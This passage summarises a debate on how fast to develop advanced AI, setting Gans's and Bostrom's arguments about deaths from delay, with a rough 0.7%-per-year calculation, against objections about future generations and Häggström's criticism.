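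Delaying adoption without running a test would lead to deaths, and no one would learn anything from it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, makes the same point about the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. However, a pause could give people time to build defences or change the law, which Koh and Sanguanmoo treat as a separate reason to go slowly.

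In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies the argument about deaths from delay to AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people who already exist are counted.

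As a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence would save everyone who would otherwise die, which is about 0.7% of the world's people each year. Delaying it by a year would then save lives overall only if the delay reduced the risk of superintelligence killing everyone by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A year of successful safety research might do that when the risk is 20%, but probably not when it is 1%.

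The surgery comparison leaves out future generations. Unlike a patient's death, human extinction would prevent them from ever being born. Anyone who gives them much weight should therefore accept a far longer delay for the same reduction in risk. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he would not endorse its narrow moral view all things considered, but thinks it may form part of a better one. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances.
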